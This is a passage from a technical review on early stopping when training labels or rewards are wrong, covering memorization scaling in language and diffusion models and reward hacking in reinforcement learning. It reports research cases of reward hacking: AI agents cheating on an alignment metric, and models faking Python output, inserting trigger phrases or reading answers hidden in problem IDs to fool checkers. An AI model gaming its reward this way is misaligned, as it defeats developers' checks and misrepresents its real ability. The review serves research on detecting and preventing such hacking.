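A figure above 100 percent means that the student did better than the same model trained on the dataset's own solutions, so the "ceiling" was not a true upper limit. In the first row, the student's accuracy rose from 75.20 to 81.50 percent. This looks like a larger improvement when expressed as gap recovered, because the supervisor and the ceiling were only about 5.6 points of accuracy apart, as calculated from the figures. With 1,319 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points, or 20 points of gap recovered, so the extra gain from stage two is uncertain. These are also the best results over several filtering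 thresholds.

The filter depends on the supervisor being inconsistent when it is wrong. If it makes the same mistake in all ten solutions, the wrong answer gets full confidence and passes. This may be why filtering doesn't always help. In the 2023 experiments, keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when about 60 percent of the labels were correct but stopped helping at around 70 to 80 percent. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead learns when to trust the supervisor, and describes the result as nearly lossless.

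In 2026, for *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Anthropic tested whether AI agents could find better methods for training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Qwen 1.5-0.5B-Chat supervised Qwen 3-4B-Base on a chat dataset. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four of the most promising published methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 percent in a combined 800 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents sometimes found unexpected ways to cheat on the measure. The results vanished in production, according to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

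None of these figures isolates the effect of the stopping point. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 comparison of stopping rules on current models, so it is unclear whether their accuracy would still peak within the first epoch, or how much accuracy perfectly timed stopping would now add.

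## How the gap changes with model size and dataset size

A larger model could fit wrong labels sooner than a smaller one and still be just as easy to stop at a good point. Suppose a small model has mostly learned the correct structure by step 20,000 and the errors by step 80,000, while a larger model reaches the same points at steps 5,000 and 20,000. The larger model learns the errors 60,000 steps earlier, but both models take four times as long to learn the errors as the structure. A developer who saves checkpoints four times as often for the larger model would have just as many to choose from between the two points. If the larger model instead learned the structure by step 10,000 and the errors by step 12,000, there would be little room to stop in between.

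How well early stopping works therefore depends on the ratio between the two learning times, which is 4 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. Studies of language models of different sizes have mostly reported how fast models memorize in absolute terms, so they do not establish this ratio.

### Larger language models and memorization

In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues at Meta trained language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted a token of training text as memorized if the model ranked it first given the preceding text. On a dataset of about 103 million tokens, larger models needed fewer passes to memorize 90 percent of the text. This was also true when models of different sizes had the same learning rate.

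The team acknowledges that the measure is the same as training accuracy. A model can rank "America" first after "the United States of" without ever having seen the passage. The measure therefore mixes shared structure with memorized details and can't show which of these the larger models learned faster.

The team came closer to measuring the ratio when they recorded how much of the training text each model had memorized before the first epoch in which its validation loss rose. This share generally grew with model size, so larger models learn more of their training text before ordinary early stopping would end the run. That would weaken early stopping as a defense if the extra text included many errors. But larger models also predict unseen text better, so the share would have grown somewhat even without extra memorization.

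Larger models also forgot less. As training continued on other text, a model's memory of earlier passages faded toward a minimum that was higher in larger models. In single-pass training, one wrong document may therefore affect a larger model for longer.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, returned to both findings with Pythia models of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used a stricter test, in which a model has memorized a passage if it can reproduce the next 32 tokens exactly from the first 32. They then split the change in a passage's loss at each training step into contributions from the passage itself, the other training text and weight decay. Each contribution has the form

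change in loss = −(sensitivity of the passage) × (size of the update) × cos(angle)

The angle is between the update and the direction that would lower the passage's loss fastest. Updates from other text tended to raise the loss on memorized passages that appeared more than five times in the training data, so the model apparently retained them only because they were repeated. These updates had almost no average effect on memorized passages that appeared five times or fewer. Other text and weight decay eroded memorized passages less in larger models, which could explain why larger models forget less.

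Eichin and colleagues say their results contradict the finding that larger models memorize faster, but they don't give memorization times for each model size. The two tests also differ so much that a larger model could be faster on one and not on the other. If a model ranks each token correctly 90 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets 32 tokens in a row right only about 3 percent of the time.

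In the 2026 study, the model with a billion parameters began memorizing within the first 1 percent of training. By then, its loss on passages that the final model could reproduce had separated from its loss on comparison passages. The model was still learning basic grammar, so no checkpoint had good grammar and none of this memorization. However, selecting passages this way probably favors those that are easiest to memorize. The study also leaves open whether its findings apply to wrong labels.

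### Why a wider network might overfit later

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, describe a setting in which larger networks overfit later. Their network has one hidden layer with *m* units:

*f*(*x*) = (1/*m*) Σ *a*ᵢ σ(*w*ᵢ · *x*)

The inputs *x* are random vectors with *d* entries, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and training adjusts both the hidden weights *w*ᵢ and the output weights *a*ᵢ. The correct label depends on a single hidden direction in the input. Each given label also contains random noise, so this study includes random annotation errors, unlike the language-model studies. The initial size of the output weights doesn't depend on the width *m*.

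Training a wide network then has three stages. The network first learns the hidden direction, within a time that doesn't grow with the width *m*, and its training and test errors fall together. The test error then stays roughly level for a long time. At times of order *m*, the training error falls toward zero while the test error rises, and the network loses the hidden direction. The ratio of this later time to the time needed to learn the direction therefore grows with the width.

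The delay arises because fitting random labels requires output weights with an average size on the order of √*m*, where *m* is the number of units, while learning the hidden direction requires no such growth. When the labels are pure noise, the weights grow roughly like *t*/√*m*, so they reach √*m* at about *t* = *m*. Ignoring constants, a network with 100 units needs weights of size 10, which it reaches at *t* = 100, while one with 10,000 units needs weights of size 100 and takes until *t* = 10,000.

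These times come from a statistical physics approximation, which matched simulations of real two-layer networks fairly well. The rigorous proof covers much less, ruling out substantial overfitting only at times well below *m*^(1/4), which is 10 rather than 10,000 for a network with 10,000 units.

The result also depends on the initial size of the output weights. If they start at a large enough multiple of √*m*, the network can fit the noise without them having to grow first. Before fitting the noise, it learns only the best linear approximation of the correct labels, so an early checkpoint would also be poor.

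Another assumption is that the ratio *n*/(*md*) stays fixed, where *n* is the number of training examples, *m* is the network's width and *d* is the number of entries in each input. If *d* doesn't change, a network that is twice as wide also trains on twice as many examples. Some of the delay in the theory could therefore come from the extra data, whereas Tirumala and colleagues compared models of different sizes on the same text. The two results don't contradict each other, because Tirumala and colleagues counted passes over a fixed text, while the theory compares fitting noise with learning structure as the dataset grows with the network.

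### Measuring both times in diffusion models

Experiments on diffusion models, which generate images, have measured both learning times while varying either model size or dataset size and keeping the other fixed. During training, the model learns to predict the random noise added to an image. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. A model that fitted its training set perfectly would turn any starting noise into a copy of a training image. Image quality therefore shows when the model has learned the shared structure, and copies show when it has begun to memorize.

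Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks of three widths on small grayscale images of faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Both learning times were inversely proportional to the network's width. The table applies their scaling rules to a training set of 1,024 faces.

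| Width | Parameters | Steps until quality levels off | Steps until copying begins | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 million | about 190,000 | about 610,000 | 3.3 |
| 32 | 4 million | about 94,000 | about 310,000 | 3.3 |
| 64 | 16 million | about 47,000 | about 150,000 | 3.3 |

The largest network began to copy annotation errors after a quarter as many training steps as the smallest, but stopping early would work equally well for both. Larger models are therefore riskier to train for a given large number of steps, but the onset of copying alone doesn't determine whether a good checkpoint exists.

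Dataset size did change the ratio. With the middle network, image quality leveled off after about 100,000 steps regardless of the number of training faces, while copying began after about 300 steps per face. With 4,096 faces, copying therefore began at about 1.2 million steps, 12 times as long as quality took to level off. With fewer than about 330 faces, copying would begin before quality leveled off, so no checkpoint would produce good images without copies.

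*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) found the same dependence on dataset size in models with about 500 million parameters, trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. The training time before memorization began was roughly proportional to the number of images. By the end of training, copies made up 1 percent of the generated images for the largest training set and 100 percent for the smaller ones. With 16,384 images, the checkpoint from when memorization began produced no copies and had the best image quality of the run. Memorization was also delayed in proportion to dataset size in a text model with 165 million parameters.

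In another test, they trained two models on sets of 2,048 faces with no images in common and had both generate images from the same starting noise. The two models produced nearly identical faces until memorization began. After that, each model's images drifted toward its own training set. The early checkpoints must therefore have contained mostly structure common to both sets.

Both teams found that memorization began at a step number proportional to the size of the training set, even when they used the entire set at every step. Each image then counts once per step, so before it starts copying, a model trained on 4,096 images has to see each one about four times as many times as a model trained on 1,024. With a fixed batch size, doubling the dataset also halves how often each image appears, but this result shows that less frequent repetition can't be the only reason copying starts later on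 larger sets.

More data can also let a model learn harder structure before it memorizes. Favero and colleagues trained models on strings from an artificial grammar with three levels of rules, where each level required about four times as many examples and training steps as the one below. Learning all three levels required about 4,096 strings. With 256 strings, the model produced valid strings only by copying training examples, whereas with 16,384 it learned the whole grammar before copying began. A model therefore learns different parts of the shared structure at different times, and if the dataset is small, stopping before memorization may capture only the simple parts.

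### Why memorizing one example takes longer in a larger dataset

The linear model's formula for learning speed, λ = *p s*², where *p* is a feature's frequency and *s* is its strength, suggests an explanation. A detail that occurs in only one of *n* examples has *p* = 1/*n*, so its learning speed is *s*²/*n* and its learning time grows in proportion to *n*. A feature found in half the examples has *p* = 0.5 whatever the size of the dataset, so its learning time stays the same.

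Favero and colleagues made a similar argument for kernel regression, a method that approximates very wide networks whose vectors ∇*h* stay fixed during training. They split what a diffusion model learns into a part that belongs to the whole population of images and a local part around each training image, which pulls nearby noisy images toward it. The rate of the population part doesn't depend on the number of training images, *P*. The local part around one image affects only 1/*P* of the training data, and the time needed to fit it is at least of the order

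*P* / σ^ν

Here σ is the amount of noise added to the images, assumed small, and ν depends on how smooth the kernel is. If ν is 1, halving the noise or doubling the number of images doubles the memorization time. In experiments with one-hidden-layer networks, memorization times followed this formula, even in networks whose features changed during training.

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, looked for these fast and slow patterns in the eigenvalues of the matrix that records how strongly a step on one training example changes the output for another. They found a first group of eigenvalues that grow in proportion to *n*, whose patterns describe features common to the data, and a second group that don't grow with *n*, whose patterns describe details of individual noisy images. Because the loss is an average over *n* examples, a pattern's learning time is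 proportional to *n* divided by its eigenvalue, so it stays constant for the first group and grows with *n* for the second.

They also tested whether the slow patterns cause the copying by training a network on 256 faces with a penalty that mainly held those patterns back. The network produced no copies during 10,000 steps, whereas without the penalty about half of its images were copies by the end. The penalty didn't worsen the test loss, so developers may be able to suppress memorization directly as well as by stopping early.

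### From copied images to wrong labels

These experiments study how diffusion models copy training examples, and their data contain no wrong labels. A diffusion model that fits its training target perfectly cannot produce anything new, but a classifier that has memorized every wrong label may still classify many new images correctly. Urfin and colleagues also show that their second group of eigenvalues exists only because the model trains on each image with several different noise patterns. Ordinary regression with random label errors has no such group. The measured times and the harm from memorization therefore don't transfer directly to classifiers.

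The argument about frequency probably carries over, because a model can fit a random error only through details of that one example. In the earlier example of 1,000 cats, the shared pattern had an eigenvalue about 100 times as large as the patterns specific to individual cats. With 10,000 cats and the same overlap between images, the ratio would be about 1,000. A systematic error, such as labelling every animal on a lead as a dog, is different because if 20 percent of the images show an animal on a lead, that share stays the same when the developer collects more images from the same source.

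The table illustrates this with the two invented examples. Every row uses the same time unit, and in each the network learns 95 percent of the correct structure by about *t* = 3.

| Number of images | Random errors: mislabelled cats become "dog" | Systematic error: cats on leads become "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | *t* = 47 | *t* = 8 |
| 10,000 | *t* = 470 | *t* = 8 |
| 100,000 | *t* = 4,700 | *t* = 8 |

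A hundred times more data widens the gap for random errors a hundredfold but doesn't change it for the systematic error. More data can also help the network learn a rare systematic error. If one cat in a thousand wears a bell and annotators label those cats "dog", a set of 1,000 cat pictures contains about one example, which the network can only memorize. A set of a million contains about 1,000 examples, enough for the network to learn the rule and apply it to new pictures.

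Some systematic errors take longer to learn as the dataset grows. If a faulty import script mislabelled 50 images before someone fixed it, those images make up a smaller share of a larger dataset, so the learning time grows with *n*. The time stays constant only if the source keeps producing the error at the same rate.

The effect of model size on systematic errors is less clear. In earlier experiments, larger student models shared fewer of their supervisors' errors, and only larger models preferred correct solutions to random mistakes. Both results come from comparing models after training, so they don't measure learning speed.

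### When test error falls a second time

Training past the first good stopping point is sometimes worthwhile. In epoch-wise double descent, test error falls, rises as the model fits annotation errors, and then falls again if training continues. A patience rule that stops training during the rise prevents the second fall.

This can happen when some of the correct structure takes even longer to learn than the errors. Suppose a model learns common structure at rate 1, random errors at rate 0.1 and rare structure at rate 0.01. With a squared loss and invented amounts, its test error could be

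60e^(−2*t*) + 10(1 − e^(−0.1*t*))² + *S* e^(−0.02*t*)

The first term is the common structure that the model hasn't learned yet, the second is the harm from the errors it has fitted, and the third is the missing rare structure. *S* is the test error that the rare structure accounts for at the start.

| Time | Test error if *S* = 15 | Test error if *S* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.9 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 17.5 | 10.8 |
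| 40 | 16.4 | 11.9 |
| 100 | 12.0 | 10.7 |
| 300 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The test error falls a second time in both columns, but the later model is better only when *S* is 15. The first minimum is therefore a poor place to stop when learning the rare structure lowers test error more than fitting the wrong labels raises it. This is more likely when few labels are wrong, or when the dataset contains many unusual but correctly labelled cases. Double descent can have other causes in real networks, because their features change during training.

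A second fall in error doesn't always make up for the rise before it. In Montanari and Urbani's theory, the network ends with a higher test error than it had during the long middle stage. Favero and colleagues' diffusion models also lost image quality once they started to copy training images, with no sign of a later recovery in these runs.

A developer can keep the checkpoint from the first minimum in validation error, continue training, and compare the two models later, though this takes more computing time. The comparison needs some audited labels if the annotation errors may be systematic. For example, a model might learn the correct structure, then memorize random errors, and finally learn a systematic error that takes longer to pick up. If the validation labels share that systematic error, the validation error can fall, rise and fall again, as in double descent. The second fall would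 then come from the model learning the systematic error, and the model's accuracy on correct labels could be getting worse.

### Frontier models

None of these experiments approaches the scale of the frontier models of 2026. The largest language model tested had 13 billion parameters and dates from 2022. The cleanest measurement of the ratio covers only networks with 1 to 16 million parameters, and Bonnaire and colleagues note that a wider range is needed. A ratio that stays constant across such small networks could still change in models many thousands of times larger.

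To measure the gap at frontier scale, a developer would train models of several sizes on the same data, with known random and systematic errors, and test many checkpoints to see how much of the correct structure and how many of the errors the models have learned. This may be most useful in fine-tuning, where very large models often train on only thousands of labels. Models should memorize random errors faster in such a small dataset, but pretraining may also help them learn the intended task faster. These studies don't show which effect is larger.

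## Long reinforcement-learning runs with an imperfect reward

In reinforcement learning, unlike training on fixed labels, the error rate can change during the run, because the model writes the answers that the checker scores. Suppose 1 percent of a model's answers contain a phrase that the checker always accepts, and training doubles the odds of that phrase every five steps. The phrase appears in 24 percent of answers after 25 steps and 91 percent after 50.

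A model is reward hacking when it earns proxy reward (the score used in training) in ways that don't earn true reward (the score the designer intended). Early stopping helps only if the model learns much of the task before reward hacking dominates its answers.

### Comparing answers in a group

Most of the experiments below use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program or another model marks each answer as right (1) or wrong (0). In a common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same problem, and the training program compares their rewards:

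advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If one of four answers gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantages are +1.73 for the first answer and −0.58 for each of the others. The advantages are the same whether the first answer is correct or the checker accepted it by mistake. If all four answers get 1, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

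### Random errors and the factor J

Suppose the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability *a*, the false-positive rate, and rejects a right one with probability *b*, the false-negative rate. If these errors are random, nothing else about the answer matters. A right answer then earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong one earns *a*, so the difference between them is

J = 1 − *a* − *b*

With a false-positive rate of 10 percent and a false-negative rate of 20 percent, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1, so J is 0.7. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write the same result as

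expected proxy reward = J × true reward + *a*

Subtracting the group mean removes the constant *a*, so random errors shrink the useful signal without changing its direction if J is positive. The derivation assumes that both error rates are the same for every problem and answer.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this factor to predict how a whole run develops. Let *w* be the probability that the model gives a wrong answer to a problem. In their simplest model, it changes at the rate

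d*w*/d*t* = −η (J/σ) *w*²(1 − *w*)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, *w* falls toward zero. When J is zero, there is no systematic learning, and when J is negative, *w* rises toward one. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs with artificial errors in the rewards. Accuracy on held-out problems improved when J was positive and got worse when it was negative.

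According to Rad and colleagues, a positive J mostly affects the speed of learning, and a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. But the delay can be much longer near the end of training, because σ also depends on the reward errors. With false-positive and false-negative rates of 25 percent each, their equation gives half the normal speed when the model is wrong half the time, about a third when it is wrong 10 percent of the time, and about a ninth when it is wrong 1 percent of the time. Late in training, each halving of the model's error rate takes about 41 percent more steps than the previous one if the rewards are correct, and twice as many if there are false negatives. A run of fixed length can therefore end well below the accuracy the model would eventually have reached.

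Under this theory, early stopping has little benefit. If J is positive, true accuracy rises throughout the run, and stopping early only loses some of the gain. If J is negative, every step lowers accuracy, so the best checkpoint is the one from before training. An image classifier memorizes random errors because it is trained repeatedly on the same wrong labels, whereas this checker makes a new random decision each time it scores an answer.

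### Why studies of noisy rewards disagree

Experiments broadly support the prediction that models can learn despite many random errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and reversed the test results for some groups of answers, chosen at random each time a problem came up. With 20 percent of the groups reversed, average performance late in training was within one percentage point of normal, although the 95 percent interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The loss was about 2 points at 30 percent and substantial at 40 percent and above.

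Reversing a whole group flips the sign of all its advantages but otherwise preserves the comparison between answers. With 30 percent of groups reversed, 70 percent push the model the right way and 30 percent the wrong way, leaving a net 40 percent of the normal signal. This equals J, because both error rates are 30 percent. Mislabeling individual answers also distorts the comparison within a group, and it did more damage at the same error rate.

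| Test results reversed at a rate of 10 percent | Best validation score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.900 |
| All results for a group of answers | 0.891 |
| One test's results, across a group of answers | 0.893 |
| All results for one answer | 0.864 |
| Individual results | 0.854 |

Several rows come from only two runs, so the smaller differences mean little. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model as the checker and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter model. The two checkers differed in both the number and the kind of errors they made, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

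Other studies found much larger losses. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies and concluded that most of the apparent contradictions come from differences in the type of error and the training setup. They cite one study in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02 percent on a math test after training with rewards reversed on 40 percent of the problems, compared with 75.85 percent without errors. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent were reversed, even though J was 0.4. In another study, random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

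The second study used a fixed number of epochs and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty helps explain the losses. Reward errors weaken the signal for correct answers but not the penalty, so the two balance at a lower accuracy. More training may not close the gap in such a run.

A third study in the survey used the model's own mistakes as wrong reference answers. These errors stay attached to particular problems, much like wrong labels in a fixed dataset. Accuracy across five math tests fell by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. This noise breaks the assumption behind J because whether the checker accepts a wrong answer depends on which wrong answer the model gives.

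The theory also does not easily explain results from completely random rewards, where J is zero. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a popular math test after training with random rewards, nearly as much as the 29.1 points it gained with correct ones. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the test problems. A rising score on an old benchmark may therefore be weak evidence that the checker is good enough.

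### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

Systematic errors are a bigger problem because a model can change its answers to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested several kinds of systematic error on arithmetic problems with three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps. At each step, each model wrote four answers to each of 64 problems it had not trained on before.

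The researchers could compute the correct answer to every problem, so they could measure true reward throughout training. They added errors to the checker's decisions. The table shows how often the final models answered new problems correctly. Before training, under the same sampling settings, Qwen was right 20.6 percent of the time and OLMo 16.2 percent.

| Error in the checker | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
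|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
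| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

"Delay" means that true reward rises more slowly but eventually reaches about the normal level. OLMo with half its right answers rejected fits this definition only loosely, since it was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps. Stopping a delayed run early makes the result worse because the model is still learning the task.

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning because the models could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. It rejected almost all correct answers at first, but Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned the task. OLMo got past the language detector by repeating English words in its answers.

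In a plateau, true reward rises and then levels off below its normal level. When the checker accepted answers close to the right one, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100 percent by about step 50. Almost every answer in a group then received the same reward, so the model had little to learn from. This fits the theory for random errors, in which J falls to nearly zero when the checker accepts almost everything. Stopping a run on a plateau saves computing time but doesn't give a better model than continuing it.

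The collapse with "python" doesn't fit that theory. This checker always accepts right answers, so J equals 1 minus the false-positive rate and cannot be negative. True accuracy can still fall because the false positives favor a particular way of answering.

Suppose 90 percent of a model's answers use ordinary reasoning, which is right 20 percent of the time, and 10 percent use made-up Python output, which is right 2 percent of the time. The checker accepts all the Python answers but only a fifth of the others. Training therefore favors Python, and true accuracy falls from about 18 percent toward 2 percent. The initial false-positive rate is only about 12 percent, so J is 0.88. If the errors were random, this value of J would delay learning only slightly.

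The models in the experiment did much the same thing. They wrote code and invented its output, often giving the wrong number, rather than just adding the word "python" to a normal solution. When the word was "Certainly", they put it at the start of a mostly correct solution, which did less harm.

These outcomes were similar across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but they depended on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty rule had no effect. With a checker that accepted nearly correct answers, this model collapsed at most of the tolerances where the other models only plateaued.

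### Predicting which errors do damage

Egashira and colleagues found that two measurements of the starting model helped to predict the outcome. One is how often the trigger appears. The other, which they call conditional advantage, is the average advantage of answers that contain the trigger, calculated with correct rewards:

C(*t*) = (1/|*S*ₜ|) Σ A\*(*y*), summed over answers *y* in *S*ₜ

Here *S*ₜ is the set of answers containing trigger *t*, and A\* is an answer's advantage under a perfect checker. A positive value means that answers with the trigger are more often correct than other answers to the same problems.

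The team trained about 60 models, each with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Each phrase appeared in 5 to 15 percent of the starting model's answers. Four examples show the general pattern.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
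| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread because they often appeared in correct solutions. Once most answers contained such a phrase, the checker accepted nearly everything and learning stalled. "Let me verify" was rare and associated with wrong answers, so the model learned to solve the problems without it. "Reason step by" was also associated with wrong answers, but it was frequent enough to spread before correct reasoning did, and the model repeated the instructions instead of solving the problem.

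The checker's overall error rate at the start of a run is a poor guide to how much damage it will do. A version modified to accept near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than the original but did more damage, especially to OLMo. Errors that were hard to exploit did less harm. When the checker accepted answers in a certain range of lengths, the false-positive rate usually stayed below 30 percent and the errors only delayed the run.

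To calculate conditional advantage, a developer needs a suspected trigger and correct rewards for a sample of answers. A developer who already knows the trigger could often just repair the checker, so the method is more useful for ranking suspected flaws that would be hard to fix, such as a language model's preference for certain phrases.

Occasional use of a correct checker also helped. For errors that caused a plateau, using it at one step in ten was enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For the "python" error, training still collapsed at that frequency, though a little more slowly, and preventing the collapse required the correct checker at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger, but they learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted everything, so the useful signal came only from the correct checker. For plateaus, paying for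 a few reliable scores during the run therefore seems a better use of money than looking for the perfect stopping point.

### When true reward rises and then falls

Early stopping is more useful when the model first improves at the task and only later learns to exploit the reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the standard example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its ratings. When they trained a language model against one of the smaller reward models, the score from the large reward model rose at first and then fell, while the score from the smaller one kept rising.

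They described the true reward in reinforcement learning with the formula

R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

where *d* measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point. (It is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The peak is at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). With invented values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β, true reward rises to about 1.8 at a distance of 4.5, falls to 1.35 at a distance of 8, and returns to zero at about 12.

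A developer could estimate α and β and stop near the peak, but the estimates require true scores from earlier runs. The curve also describes a gradual decline under a learned reward model, while a run that discovers a trigger such as "python" may change much more abruptly.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski and colleagues (2023) proposed a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing the true reward exactly. They represent the model's behavior as a list of how often it takes each action in each situation. The expected reward is the dot product of this list and a list of rewards. Early in training, the behavior can move almost directly toward higher proxy reward. Later it runs into limits, since no action can happen more than 100 percent of the time, and has to move at an angle to that direction.

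Let θ be the largest possible angle between the proxy reward and the true reward, and let φ be the angle between the proxy reward and the next change in behavior. The angle between that change and the true reward is then at most θ + φ. As long as this sum is no more than 90 degrees, the change can't reduce the true reward. The rule is therefore to stop when

φ > 90° − θ

If the proxy is within 30 degrees of the true reward, training can continue until the next change is more than 60 degrees away from the proxy. The guarantee assumes that the developer knows a valid limit for the angle between the proxy and the true reward, that the environment is small enough to compute these angles, and that training follows the steepest available increase in proxy reward. A language model can write too many different answers to list, and nobody has a reliable way to find the angle between a typical checker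 and the true reward. The rule is also based on the worst true reward within the limit, so it may end a run that would have kept improving.

### How early hacking begins

The time before hacking takes over varies widely. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), the researchers hid the answer to each math problem in its identification number. Hacking was dominant by about step 20. The model's accuracy rose sharply during training, but its accuracy on test problems stagnated or fluctuated. Stopping before step 20 would have prevented most of the hacking, but the model had improved little at math by then.

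In another run, described in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the proxy reward did not diverge from a trusted score until about step 450. The survey also describes an experiment in which five of ten runs with different random seeds collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, a behavior it settled into within about 170 steps. A stopping step chosen from one successful run may therefore be too late for another, even with the same model and data.

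Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied the start of hacking more precisely in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B using a language model to grade its open-ended answers against a list of criteria, called a rubric. They added 0.5 to the score whenever a second model detected a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise for the answer itself. This let them record the scores with and without the bonus separately during training.

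They defined the onset of hacking as the step at which two signals had both crossed their thresholds: the average difference between the two scores, and the share of high-scoring answers with the rewarded feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. The original score is only a practical reference for quality, since the grader could have other flaws.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset |
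|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Praise for the answer itself | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Following instructions | Particular format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Health questions | Praise for the answer itself | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 |

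In two other settings, no hacking appeared during the run. The odds ratio compares how often good and bad answers contained the feature in the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. Within each task, hacking began earlier when the ratio was higher, probably because learning the task also made the feature more common. Only six runs led to hacking, so this pattern needs to be tested elsewhere before it can be used for reliable predictions.

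This result complicates early stopping because the model learns features that accompany good answers soonest, which leaves the least time to learn the task when the flaw in the reward looks most harmless. After onset, the share of answers with the feature usually rose by at least 40 percent within 100 steps. The exception was the format feature, which was harder for Qwen3-4B to produce.

The team also built a language-model agent that searched the training logs for the onset of hacking, without access to the original score or the identity of the bonus. It compared early and late answers, looked for features that had become more common, and then narrowed down when the change began. The best version found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of the onset were off by an average of 20 steps. Because the agent compares early and late parts of a run, it is better suited to choosing an earlier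 checkpoint afterward than to detecting hacking as it starts.

### Predicting onset before training

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict, before starting a run, when hacking would take over. They recorded 325 training runs on programming problems, using models with 600 million and 4 billion parameters. In one set of runs, the model could write its own tests and earn full reward by making them too easy. In another, it could write a program that handled only the examples shown in the problem. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the answers were hacks.

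The starting model's hacking rate was not enough to predict onset, since some models that hacked more before training took longer to reach the 50 percent threshold. Having the model write more answers per problem could make onset earlier, probably because the model had more chances to find a rare exploit. Training on easy problems first also tended to make onset earlier, possibly because the later, harder problems produced few correct answers to compete with the hacks.

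SimHack is a small program that simulates these changes. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that the model will write a correct answer, a hack or something else. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of answers, then updates the probabilities for those problems and others using patterns fitted to real runs. Repeating the simulation gives a range of possible onset times.

The team fitted the simulator to ten runs with the smaller model and used it to predict onset for the larger one under eight training plans. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3 percent on average. Predicting onset in five real runs from five others with the same plan gave an average error of 23.5 percent, which shows how much onset varied between runs.

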